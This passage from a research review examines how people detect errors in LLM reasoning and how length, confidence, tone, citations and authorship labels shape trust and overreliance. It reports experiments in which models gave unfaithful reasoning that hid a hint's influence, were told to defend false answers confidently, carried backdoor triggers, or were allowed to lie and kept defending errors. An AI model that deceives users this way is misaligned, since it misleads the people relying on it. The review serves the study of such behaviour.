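Readers can also locate errors quite precisely. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning on arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats. Some of the reasoning contained one planted error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise. When the reasoning was step-by-step text, participants identified the faulty step 95.5% of the time and reported an error in only 7.7% of the correct reasoning. When it applied a general template to the problem, they identified the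 faulty step 52.2% of the time. These rates are based on small counts, and 95.5% is probably 21 out of 22.

The same participants often disagreed about which step led most directly to the answer. Their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, depending on the format, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A reader can check a sum without knowing which sentences influenced the model, which may be why people did well at checking the reasoning and badly on the sentence-removal questions. They did not always prefer the format that helped them most. More of them chose reasoning that began with an explicit plan, but they wrongly reported errors in 19.2% of the correct reasoning in that format.

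### Omissions that leave no trace in the text

In the experiments by Park and Lim, readers could find most faults by comparing one sentence with another, or with the picture or problem. Danry and colleagues found that people believed some deceptive explanations less when the reason did not support the conclusion. Unfaithful reasoning may contain no such fault. In Young's test, a model that followed the professor's hint to a wrong answer had to make a mistake in its scientific argument. An expert could have found the mistake and seen that the answer was wrong, but not that the professor's opinion had caused it. If the hint had been right, as in the Canberra example, the argument might have contained no mistake.

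An unmentioned hint is also harder to discover than the missing steps in the moral judgements. Those participants had the picture and the description, so they could in principle work out what was missing, but a reader has to know that a hint existed to suspect that it influenced the answer. A user who wrote "I think it's Canberra" might wonder whether the model simply agreed, while one whose assistant inferred a political preference from old emails may not know that it read them. Gema and colleagues found that models were least likely to state their intention to tailor an answer when the cue was implicit and came through a tool, as in the email example.

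## How length, confidence, tone and labels raise or lower trust

Readers who cannot check an answer often judge whether it is right by how long it is, how sure it sounds, whether it cites sources and who supposedly wrote it. As with explanations, such a cue helps only if it is more common among right answers than among wrong ones.

Take an invented reader who looks only at length, accepting 90% of long answers and 50% of short ones. How many right and wrong answers they accept depends on how many of each are long:

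| Which answers are long | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of right ones, 30% of wrong ones | 78% | 62% |
| 70% of both | 78% | 78% |
| All of them | 90% | 90% |

The gap between the two acceptance rates, H for right answers and F for wrong ones, is a product of two differences:

- H − F = (a₁ − a₀) × (q_R − q_W)

Here a₁ and a₀ are the shares of answers with and without the cue that the reader accepts, and q_R and q_W are the shares of right and wrong answers that have the cue. If right and wrong answers have the cue equally often, it can't help the reader tell them apart, however much the reader relies on it. In the last row of the table, the model always writes at length, so the reader accepts more answers, both right and wrong, and can no longer use length, their only cue, to tell them apart.

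### Length and stated confidence

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a question, and researchers can use these to measure its confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared this internal confidence with the confidence of 301 people, who saw only the question and the model's response and estimated the probability that the answer was right. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured the model's confidence by the probability of the option it chose. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

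The researchers describe two gaps between models and readers. The calibration gap is the difference in how closely each one's confidence matches the model's actual accuracy. To measure the match, they sorted answers into bands by confidence and compared the average confidence in each band with the share of right answers:

- expected calibration error = sum over all bands of (answers in band ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

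The discrimination gap is the difference between how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and how well people's confidence does. The measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer receives more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Model and questions | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of readers' confidence |
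|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Under the same bell-curve assumptions, these figures correspond to a d' of about 1 for the models and about a third for the readers. The models' probabilities contained a good deal of information about which answers were wrong, but readers got little of it from the text.

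When the paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, UC Irvine (2025) reported that people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models. That result depends partly on which questions were asked. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. Participants who expected the models' usual accuracy would have been overconfident for that reason alone. But misjudging the models' average accuracy can't explain the discrimination gap, because that error affects right and wrong answers alike.

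In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write nine versions of each response, combining three levels of confidence ("sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure") with a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the median lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words. Each question appeared about equally often in every version, so neither the confidence wording nor the length was related to whether the answer was right.

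People relied on both cues anyway, becoming more confident with each step from "not sure" to "sure" and with each step in length. A hundred words of explanation raised their confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones, as in the second row of the invented example. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for responses with no explanation, and the data favoured no difference by about four to one.

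Telling GPT-3.5 how confident to sound also changed the reasons it gave. One question described a moving cart that hits a second cart and sticks to it, and asked what the two then have in common. GPT-3.5 had correctly chosen velocity. When told to sound unsure, it suggested that the carts might be moving in different directions, even though they were stuck together. So participants may have been reacting to an invented objection as well as to the words "not sure".

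In the moral reasoning study by Park and colleagues, hedged wording lowered trust only slightly, possibly because a "might" inside the reasoning is easier to overlook than a direct warning such as "I am not sure that the answer is A." When Steyvers and colleagues selected only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed, so researchers have considered matching wording to confidence as a remedy.

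### Answers that a model defends but doubts

A model can sound sure of an answer that it rates as probably false. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) had models rate their own responses from 0 to 1 on belief (how likely the answer was to be correct) and commitment (how firmly the model could defend it if challenged). When the researchers told the open model Qwen3-32B to give false answers with maximum certainty in ethical dilemmas, its deceptive responses averaged 0.85 for commitment and 0.05 for belief.

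The two ratings also diverged when nobody had asked for a falsehood. In scenarios that pressured Qwen to mislead, another model flagged some of Qwen's responses as deceptive. Average belief was 0.35 for the flagged responses and 0.81 for the others, while average commitment was 0.56 and 0.74. Belief therefore distinguished deceptive responses better than commitment did, but users normally don't see it. It is also unreliable, because some models trained to answer falsely whenever a certain trigger appeared gave high belief ratings to their false answers.

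Asad and colleagues tested whether commitment matters to readers by showing student volunteers pairs of deceptive responses to the same prompt and asking which was more likely to influence their own thinking or decision. Excluding ties, the students chose the response with higher commitment 37 times out of 47, or 79% of the time (95% interval 64% to 89%). The interval treats the choices as independent, but they came from at most 15 people.

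The choice may also have had other causes. One response in each pair came from the original Qwen and the other from a version trained to prefer unethical options, so the two could differ in what they recommended and how firmly. In a separate task, the correlation between commitment and how confident a response sounded to readers was 0.32, so commitment accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how confident responses sounded. Since both responses in a pair were deceptive, the test can't show whether a firmly stated falsehood would be chosen over an honest answer.

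### Conversational tone

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether a more conversational style makes people trust false health information. Their 477 participants believed they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each sent it one question from a prepared list and received misinformation in either a more conversational style or a less conversational one. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

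People trusted the more conversational version more. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. A chatbot that seems less mechanical may be more pleasant to talk to, but its tone doesn't affect whether its claims are true, such as the claim that ginger works better than chemotherapy.

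The researchers also varied whether people could verify the claim. Some could not, some saw only a small warning icon, some could click a button to check the claim, and some had to click it before continuing. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that nearly half of the people with a choice checked the claim, and that trust fell only among people who clicked, not among those who saw only the warning icon.

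Every claim in the experiment was false, so lower trust was always an improvement. The results can't show whether a conversational style also makes people trust correct information more, or whether checking would have restored their trust in it.

One study suggests that a friendly tone can do particular harm when a chatbot is wrong. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and either a warm or a neutral chatbot, which answered half the questions wrongly. For example, it might name Asian elephants instead of bottlenose dolphins as the first non-primates to recognise themselves in a mirror. People agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral one's, even though they could look up the answers elsewhere.

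If warmth increased agreement with wrong answers more than with right ones, it made people worse at telling them apart. But people may already have accepted most of the right answers, which would leave little room for an increase. The earlier results on warmth that Yazan and colleagues review are mixed. In one study, warmth didn't make people more willing to accept chatbots. In another, people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse.

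### Citations that few people open

Unlike tone and length, a citation gives readers a way to check the answer. But the experiment by Ding and colleagues suggests that citations affect trust mostly just by being present. In it, 303 people asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations found by searching for the answer, while others saw links from earlier participants' questions.

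Even the relevant citations were a kind of post-hoc explanation. The researchers searched the web for them only after ChatGPT had answered, so the citations didn't show where the answer had come from.

Answers with citations received higher trust ratings than answers without them, but answers with five citations were rated no higher than answers with one. However, the test that compared none, one and five treated about 3,040 ratings as if each came from a different person. If ratings by the same person had a correlation of about 0.27 or more, the test's result would no longer be statistically significant.

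Random citations raised trust less than relevant ones. The page showed each citation only as a number, and readers had to move the mouse over it to see the web address. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or just under 10%. For the rest, they couldn't tell whether a citation was random. The difference must therefore come from the answers that people checked, or from chance differences between the groups.

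People who checked a citation reported less trust in the answer. Ding and colleagues had predicted this on the theory that people monitor what they don't trust, in which case the distrust would have come before the checking. But checking may also lower trust, such as when a reader finds an irrelevant link. Liao and Sundar's experiment better separates cause from effect because it required some participants to check, regardless of whether they were suspicious.

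### Clear but inaccurate medical advice

Plain writing may also be a cue. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, a study later published in the journal *NEJM AI*, took patients' questions from a website where doctors answer them and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians rated GPT-3's responses, and the researchers sorted these into high and low accuracy. In the main experiment, 96 people without medical expertise each read ten responses without knowing who had written them:

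| Response | Judged valid | Trustworthiness (1–5) | Own understanding of it (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.58 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 4.48 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.97 |

Readers had some ability to tell GPT-3's accurate advice from its inaccurate advice (d' of about 0.5), but they leaned very strongly toward accepting both (c of about −1.4). These figures count judging a response valid as accepting it.

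Doctors may have come last because participants found their replies significantly harder to understand. Length can't explain it, since the doctors' replies averaged 47 words and GPT-3's 40 to 44. Some of the doctors' replies were carelessly written, and one about taping an American football player's hands contained several typing errors. Neither a busy doctor's typing errors nor GPT-3's clean prose is good evidence of how sound the advice is.

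The low-accuracy responses were not necessarily wrong. Each physician answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked whether a response was accurate, and three maybes and a yes were enough to put it in the low-accuracy group. Participants also only imagined that they were the patient.

### Human and AI labels

A label saying that a human wrote something often raises trust, but studies disagree about when. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic*, had 505 people rate how logical 32 comments on news articles were. Half of the comments contained a fallacy. One, for instance, argued that people in Nepal should go on fearing snakes because this tradition had saved many lives. Each participant saw a single label on all the comments, or none:

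| Label | Average rating of fallacious comments (1–5) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

Comments without a fallacy had an average rating of 3.84, which varied little with the label. The human labels therefore made people worse at telling sound arguments from fallacies. Ratings with an AI label were close to those with no label, so the difference arose because people favored supposed human authors rather than marking down AI. People who saw a human label also spent about six seconds less on each comment and afterwards reported more trust in the commenter. Fallacious comments were rated highest when labeled "human with AI assistance", which was the true label for all the comments.

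In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller difference with health information. They tracked the eye movements of 40 people reading answers by health professionals and by GPT-4o, with labels that were sometimes false. Average trust was 3.80 out of 5 with a human label and 3.67 with an AI label. The actual author made a larger difference, with average trust of 3.85 for GPT-4o's answers and 3.62 for the professionals'. With an AI label, readers looked more at the answer and less at the label, which fits the longer reading times in the fallacy study. The experiment had no unlabelled group, so it can't show whether the human label raised trust or the AI label lowered it.

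Shekar and colleagues told another 100 people that the medical responses came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI, regardless of who had written them. The labels had little effect on most ratings. The "doctor" label raised trust in GPT-3's high-accuracy responses but had no significant effect on the low-accuracy ones. In the fallacy study, by contrast, the human label helped only the faulty comments.

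Differences between the tasks may explain some of this. Anyone can find a fallacy by reading carefully, so a label that makes people read less carefully mostly benefits bad arguments, but a reader without medical training may not find an error in medical advice however closely they read. The medical result is also less certain, because only about 33 people saw each label and the researchers tested its effect on several ratings. Earlier research summarised by Nahar and colleagues is also mixed. People often rate writing and news lower when they know AI was involved, but in some decision tasks they prefer advice from an AI, particularly if they think it is more capable.

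Experts react to labels too. Three physicians who knew which medical responses came from GPT-3 rated them as less accurate and less complete than the doctors' replies. Six other physicians, who didn't know the source, found no significant difference. Differences in individual standards may explain part of this contrast. The first three had also helped to sort GPT-3's responses into high and low accuracy, apparently knowing that an AI had written them. Some of the low-accuracy advice may therefore have been better than its classification suggests, and participants' trust in it less misplaced.

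## Why people accept an answer instead of checking it

An answer's length and tone can sway only readers who judge it. A user with a question can answer it from memory, ask the model, look it up elsewhere or say "I don't know". If they ask the model, they either accept its answer or check it.

Checking isn't always worth the effort. It pays off on average when

- p × d × L > C

Checking an answer is worthwhile when the average loss it prevents is greater than the effort it takes. That average depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong, how likely a check is to reveal the error, and how much the user would lose by acting on it. Suppose a model is wrong 5% of the time, a check finds 80% of errors, and acting on a wrong answer would waste an hour. Checking then saves 2.4 minutes on average, so a three-minute check isn't worthwhile. If the model is wrong 20% of the time, the same check saves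 9.6 minutes on average and is worthwhile. But users rarely know how likely the answer in front of them is to be wrong, and they may never think about it.

### The presumption of honesty

Truth-default theory, developed by the communication researcher Timothy Levine, holds that people presume others are honest until something makes them suspicious. Levine explains in *When to believe lies* that people usually don't even think of deception without a trigger. A trigger might be a known motive to lie, odd behaviour, a warning from someone else or a statement the listener knows is false.

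People are poor at detecting lies even when they try. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 people who judged in real time, without training or aids, whether others were lying. They were right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing, and recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. If believing a statement counts as accepting it, these rates give a d' of about 0.2, which is very weak discrimination, and a c of about −0.2, which is a slight bias toward belief.

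Participants in these experiments knew that they were looking for lies, so the experiments don't test the default itself. They do show what Levine calls truth-bias, the tendency to judge more messages honest than dishonest. In his first experiment, participants showed this bias even when the researchers had made them highly suspicious. A 2019 study by Clare and Levine found that people seldom think about deception without being asked.

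Levine considers it useful to believe people by default, because communication depends on it and most people are honest most of the time. Suppose 90% of the statements someone hears are honest. A person with average ability to tell truths from lies would judge about 60% of the statements correctly, while a person who believed everything would judge 90% correctly.

A rival theory, the adaptive lie detector account, holds that people use whatever information they have. Levine and Street note in *Lie–truth judgments* that the two theories describe very different mental processes but often predict the same behaviour. A user who accepts a chatbot's answer may never have considered that it could be false, or may have considered it and decided that chatbots are usually right. An experimenter who records only whether the user accepted the answer can't tell which of these happened.

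### Errors without intent

Levine's evidence is about people deceiving other people, so it applies to language models only by analogy. Someone using a chatbot is usually trying to finish a task and, as in conversation, may need a reason to start doubting the answers. But a chatbot has no body language and rarely an obvious motive to lie, so some of the usual triggers for doubt are missing. According to *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), a set of meta-analyses, people strongly associate deception with an impression of incompetence (r = 0.59). Fluent text rarely gives that impression, even when it is false.

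Presuming that another person is telling the truth is justified by how often people are honest. A model can give a wrong answer without any intent to deceive, so presuming that its answer is true has to be justified by how often it is right about the subject at hand. Users can't learn that from their general experience with honest people.

Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, borrow Natale's term "banal deception" to describe how people form false beliefs because of the setting and their own habits of thought, without the machine intending to deceive them. They compare this to the truth-default state, in which people assume that what they are told is true unless they have a reason to doubt it. Banal deception covers ordinary mistakes as well as responses that an instruction or training has shaped to mislead.

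Zhan and colleagues surveyed 220 ChatGPT users, of whom 54% had encountered oversimplified answers and 42% outdated information, most often when using ChatGPT for research. The survey also listed factual inaccuracies, misleading implications and fabricated stories. But people can report only the problems they noticed. Someone who follows the news can recognise an outdated answer but may have no reason to suspect a well-made fabrication. The survey therefore can't show which kinds of falsehood are most common. Zhan and colleagues also interviewed 12 of the respondents and found that people became more cautious after noticing false or misleading answers.

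### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Someone who neither knows the answer nor trusts the model can decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro tested how often people do this when AI advice is available in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). Across five experiments, 3,132 people all answered the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank.

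Some participants could also get advice from a model called Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions, so that the model would probably invent an answer. In one answer, Agatha in *The Grand Budapest Hotel* wears her hair in finger waves, but in the film she wears a braid around her head.

In experiment 1a, the model answered live, but about 10% of requests failed. In the other experiments, participants saw one of three prerecorded answers to each question. Participants had to request the advice except in experiment 4, where it appeared automatically. In experiments 2 to 4, some participants earned $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and received nothing for declining.

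| Experiment | "I don't know" without AI | With AI | Right answers without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | Not reported | Not reported |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | Not reported | Not reported |
| 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
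| 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The best-known figures come from different experiments. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) presents them as a single comparison in which "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The first pair of figures is from experiment 1b, and the second is the average for people with no money at stake in experiments 2 to 4.

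The confidence figures come from experiment 2, the only one in which participants rated their confidence. When no money was at stake, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it, about two and a half times as high. The abstract's statement that confidence "nearly doubled" fits the participants with money at stake, whose averages were 37.7 and 73.5. Participants already answered "I don't know" much less often in this experiment, possibly because rating their confidence encouraged them to guess.

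The advice also replaced right answers. Across experiments 2 to 4, with no money at stake, the share of wrong answers rose from 45% without AI to 89% with it. About 26 points of this increase came from fewer "I don't know" answers, and the other 18 came from fewer right answers. Some of the lost right answers may have been vague. For example, the researchers accepted "a car" as the vehicle a character drives, but anyone who copied "Fiat 500" from the AI was wrong.

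Most participants seem to have copied the advice. When it appeared automatically and no money was at stake, they scored 7%. Someone who always copied would have scored about 6%, because only one of the 18 recorded answers, a green turtle, counted as correct. Shortening "white uniforms with dark blue trim" to "white", which the researchers also accepted, would have raised that score to as much as 11%.

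### What the money changed

Rewards and penalties made people somewhat more careful. When money was at stake, people asked for advice an average of 4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4 in experiment 2, and 4.5 times instead of 5.3 in experiment 3. The incentives also raised the share of right answers among people with AI by 5 to 7 percentage points in experiments 2 to 4. People with AI said "I don't know" more often in experiments 3 and 4, but not detectably more often in experiment 2, where the researchers explained the payments only once. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline to answer, but found no good evidence of this.

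Under these payment rules, participants gain money on average only from answers that are more than 50% likely to be right. In experiment 3, people with AI would have lost about 36 cents each over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without it. But in experiment 2, where money was at stake, people with AI were 73.5% confident on average, and answering would have been the better choice if their answers had been that likely to be right. Their mistake was believing the advice, which led them to answer.

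Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the decline in "I don't know" can't reflect sensible delegation, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But participants had no feedback, and nobody told them the advice was unreliable. Their experience with other chatbots may have given them reason to trust it. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash the same questions, the models often answered correctly, although all three failed the question about the vehicle.

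Wrong advice is useful for studying deference because researchers can distinguish it from what people would have answered by themselves. But people who follow wrong advice almost inevitably become less accurate, so the experiments can't show whether access to AI makes people more or less accurate overall. It is also unknown whether "I don't know" answers would become as rare if the advice were usually right.

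The reason for the decline is also uncertain. People may have trusted the AI, found it easier to commit to an answer that was already written, or mistaken fluency for knowledge. The base payment was only £0.30, and the researchers counted blank answers and random typing as "I don't know", so some of the apparent restraint without AI may have been a lack of effort.

### Following right and wrong advice

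An experiment that mixes right and wrong advice can better estimate the overall effect of access to AI. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,372 people in total. Participants answered seven questions, each with an answer that seems obvious but is wrong. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

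Participants could consult GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the obvious wrong one, with a short rationale. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had access to the assistant. Those with access consulted it on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the right advice and 79.8% of the wrong advice.

The second figure overstates the assistant's influence because the wrong advice was the answer many people would have given anyway, and anyone who had already thought of it would still count as following the advice. Accuracy is a better measure of influence. People without AI answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. People with access to it, whether or not they used it, got 71.0% right when the assistant was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones.

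If access made no difference to people who didn't consult the assistant, its effect on those who did must have been about twice the average for everyone with access. By this rough calculation, right advice raised their accuracy by 46 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 27. If they would have scored 45.8% without the assistant, wrong advice led more than half of those who would have been right to give a wrong answer.

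The same figures show when access to the assistant would help overall. If p is the share of questions on which it is right, people with access do as well as people without it when

- 71.0p + 31.5(1 − p) = 45.8

This gives a p of about 0.36, so an assistant that was right more than about 36% of the time would raise people's accuracy on these questions if they consulted and followed it to the same degree. In the experiment it was right about half the time, so people gained more from right advice than they lost from wrong advice. But they were also more confident than people without AI (77.0% compared with 65.3%), and their confidence did not fall significantly among those given more wrong advice.

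Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people deliberately delegate a task, for example to a calculator. But they mainly measured answers and confidence, not scrutiny, so some participants may have read the rationale carefully and found it convincing. Participants also rejected wrong advice almost three times as often as right advice, so at least some of them were evaluating it. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that deferring to a more accurate system can be the best choice.

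In the second experiment, a 30-second time limit per question didn't make people more likely to follow wrong advice. They followed 72% of it, compared with 75% without a limit. In the third experiment, rewards combined with immediate feedback raised the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 20% to 42%.

In the first experiment, people who reported more trust in AI were more likely to follow wrong advice, with odds about 3.5 times as high for each additional standard deviation of trust. Participants rated their trust after answering the questions, so following the advice could have influenced their ratings. Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where both researchers work, presents the findings as important for anyone who manages people. It is unclear how well results from trick questions apply to decisions in which managers have expertise and can ask colleagues.

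People sometimes give advice too little weight. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, an article from the University of Milano-Bicocca, describes a study in which people consistently overvalued their own judgement compared with an adviser's. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people in earlier research typically moved only about a third of the way from their own estimate toward an adviser's. One possible reason is that they already had an estimate to defend, while someone who can't remember the colour of a film character's turtle has nothing to weigh the advice against.

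### What accepting looks like on screen

Liu and colleagues looked for signs of overreliance in the logs of the 77 people who worked with planted errors. They divided each session into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds and used an algorithm to group similar sequences of actions. They kept the groups whose average level of overreliance carried over to held-out test data, and interpreted examples by hand.

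| Task | People with more overreliance | People with less overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Travel plan | Copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing | Copied and pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text |
| Article summary and travel plan | No matching pattern | Spent time reading the task page near the start |
| Quiz | Returned to the model's response for each item they ranked | Read the response, then ranked the items by themselves |
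| Article summary | Scrolled quickly and copied or pasted long passages | Moved to specific places in the text and edited them |
| Quiz | Paused, questioned the model and then accepted its answer | No matching pattern |

According to the paper, people with high overreliance skipped the task text. The logs support this only indirectly, in that the pattern of early reading never appeared in groups with high overreliance. Participants' accounts are more direct evidence. One person described giving the model the whole article and using its summary after "a rough review". Another, who relied on the model less, started with an idea of what to write, reworked the model's text to fit it, and used the model to check the word count and correct small grammatical errors.

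Part of the link between copying and overreliance comes from how Liu and colleagues measured overreliance in the summary and travel tasks. They counted planted errors in the finished work, and someone who pastes more of the model's text will tend to paste more of its errors, even if they read as carefully as everyone else. Participants also had a 15-minute limit and instructions to use the model, so they may have copied quickly to finish in time.

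A small group of nine participants paused before accepting the model's answer. They had to rank items by their importance for survival, for example on the moon, and the model defended a false ranking. It claimed, for instance, that matches are crucial on the moon because oxygen is limited. Participants noticed problems and asked questions such as "But there is no air on the moon?", but they asked the same model, which the researchers had instructed to keep justifying its errors. One participant wrote that after they discussed their disagreement, "it convinced me".

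### Doubting, checking and relying

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates reliance on an answer from two steps that can come before it, scepticism and verification. Scepticism means recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking. Verification means comparing it with another source, which may not reveal the error. A person can doubt an answer and use it anyway, or reject it without checking.

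Their review concerns AI advisers that organisations provide, such as an airline's chatbot or a hospital's medical assistant. They found little direct research on these, so most of their evidence comes from similar tasks with other systems. All 18 studies they list examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. So when an intervention changes how often people accept wrong answers, researchers often have to guess whether people became more suspicious, checked more or simply rejected more answers.

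People can doubt AI in general without doubting a particular answer. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study by Spearing and colleagues in which information about AI's weaknesses as a source made people more sceptical of AI, but didn't significantly reduce the influence of specific AI-generated misinformation. This fits the idea that people need something in the answer itself to trigger doubt, although the study did not test truth-default theory.

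Another study, by Bean and colleagues, suggests that people don't always adopt a model's answer. The researchers gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios. On their own, the models correctly identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models identified them in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people using their ordinary resources. Unlike the film questions, this task required users to describe the situation and interpret the conversation, so accurate advice did not reliably lead to accurate decisions.

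An organisation's name may give people another reason not to check. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its website's chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the site. A customer who gets an answer from a company's chatbot has little reason to check it with the company again. Blanchard and colleagues point out that companies that warn about errors often advertise the same systems as reliable. They found little research on how a company's branding affects customers' judgement of its chatbot.

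## Whether people learn that an assistant is unreliable

People who accept an answer without checking it may still find out later whether it was right, and they could learn from a few bad outcomes to rely on the assistant less. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 1,057 people.

They used the judge-advisor system, a method from research on human advice in which a person (the judge) answers a question before and after hearing from an advisor.

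### Five conversations with one assistant

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone in a canoe drops a rock overboard. It goes down, but only 19% of students in a preliminary test answered correctly. These students got 47% right across all 30 questions, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

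Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each. In the first three experiments, the adviser was usually GPT-4.5, which had instructions to defend a particular answer and permission to lie. In the first four conversations, it defended the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people adopted its answer:

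| Experiment and adviser | Correct answers shown | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, language model | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, language model | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, language model | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3, language model | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 3, one-line hint | Yes | 25% | Not tested | 6% |
| 3, one-line hint | No | 19% | Not tested | 16% |
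| 4, language model | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |
| 4, human | Yes | 51% | 45% | Not tested |

In Experiment 1, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation. Among those whose assistant had been wrong four times in a row, 61% still adopted its answer to the fifth question. The researchers had expected about 40% to switch by chance, because the students had felt very unsure about that question. This group rated the assistant's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, so many of them followed an adviser they considered unreliable. They also couldn't tell why it had been wrong, and gave similar ratings to accidental error (5.7 out of 7) and deliberate deception (5.9).

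In Experiment 2, another 128 students had the same conversations without seeing the correct answers. About nine in ten adopted the assistant's final answer, regardless of how accurate it had been. Students with the always-right assistant gave lower estimates of its errors than the other groups gave for theirs, so they had noticed something, but this didn't visibly change what they did.

Nearly everyone in Experiment 2 switched, so the assistant's record could make little difference. Experiment 3 made switching harder. Each of its 420 students ended with the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers also randomly assigned students to see the correct answers or not, so differences between groups recruited at different times couldn't explain the result.

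When students saw the correct answers, the always-right assistant persuaded 67% of them to abandon a correct belief, and the always-wrong one persuaded 21%. When they didn't see the answers, the figures were 38% and 48%. This difference was not significant, and with about 50 people in each group, it is very imprecise. The true difference could plausibly range from a 30-point advantage for the always-wrong assistant to a 10-point advantage for the always-right one. A good record might therefore make an assistant slightly more persuasive even when students don't see the correct answers, but by much less than the 46 points observed when they do.

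### Is trust only lost?

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is "lost rather than gained". In Experiment 1, the always-wrong assistant persuaded 56% of the people who disagreed with it in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. Experiment 2, where people received no feedback, showed no such decline.

However, Experiment 3 suggests that people can gain trust too. Feedback lowered the always-wrong assistant's success from 48% to 21% and raised the always-right assistant's from 38% to 67%. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for that 29-point rise is 10 to 48 points. Students also learned from the feedback that two answers they had been sure of were wrong, which may have made them more willing to defer to an assistant that had been right. In Experiments 1 and 2, most people followed the assistant from the start, so a good record could not increase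 their reliance much.

Students who had correctly learned from the assistant's good record that it was reliable were the most likely to give up a right answer when it later misled them.

### Learning what the assistant's word is worth

People may learn from feedback how reliable an assistant is without evaluating its arguments. The assistant's answer is a cue, as are the answer's length and tone, and psychologists call how often a cue points to the right answer its validity. Someone can learn this validity by counting how often the assistant turns out to be right, even if they understand nothing about the subject, but they need to know the outcomes.

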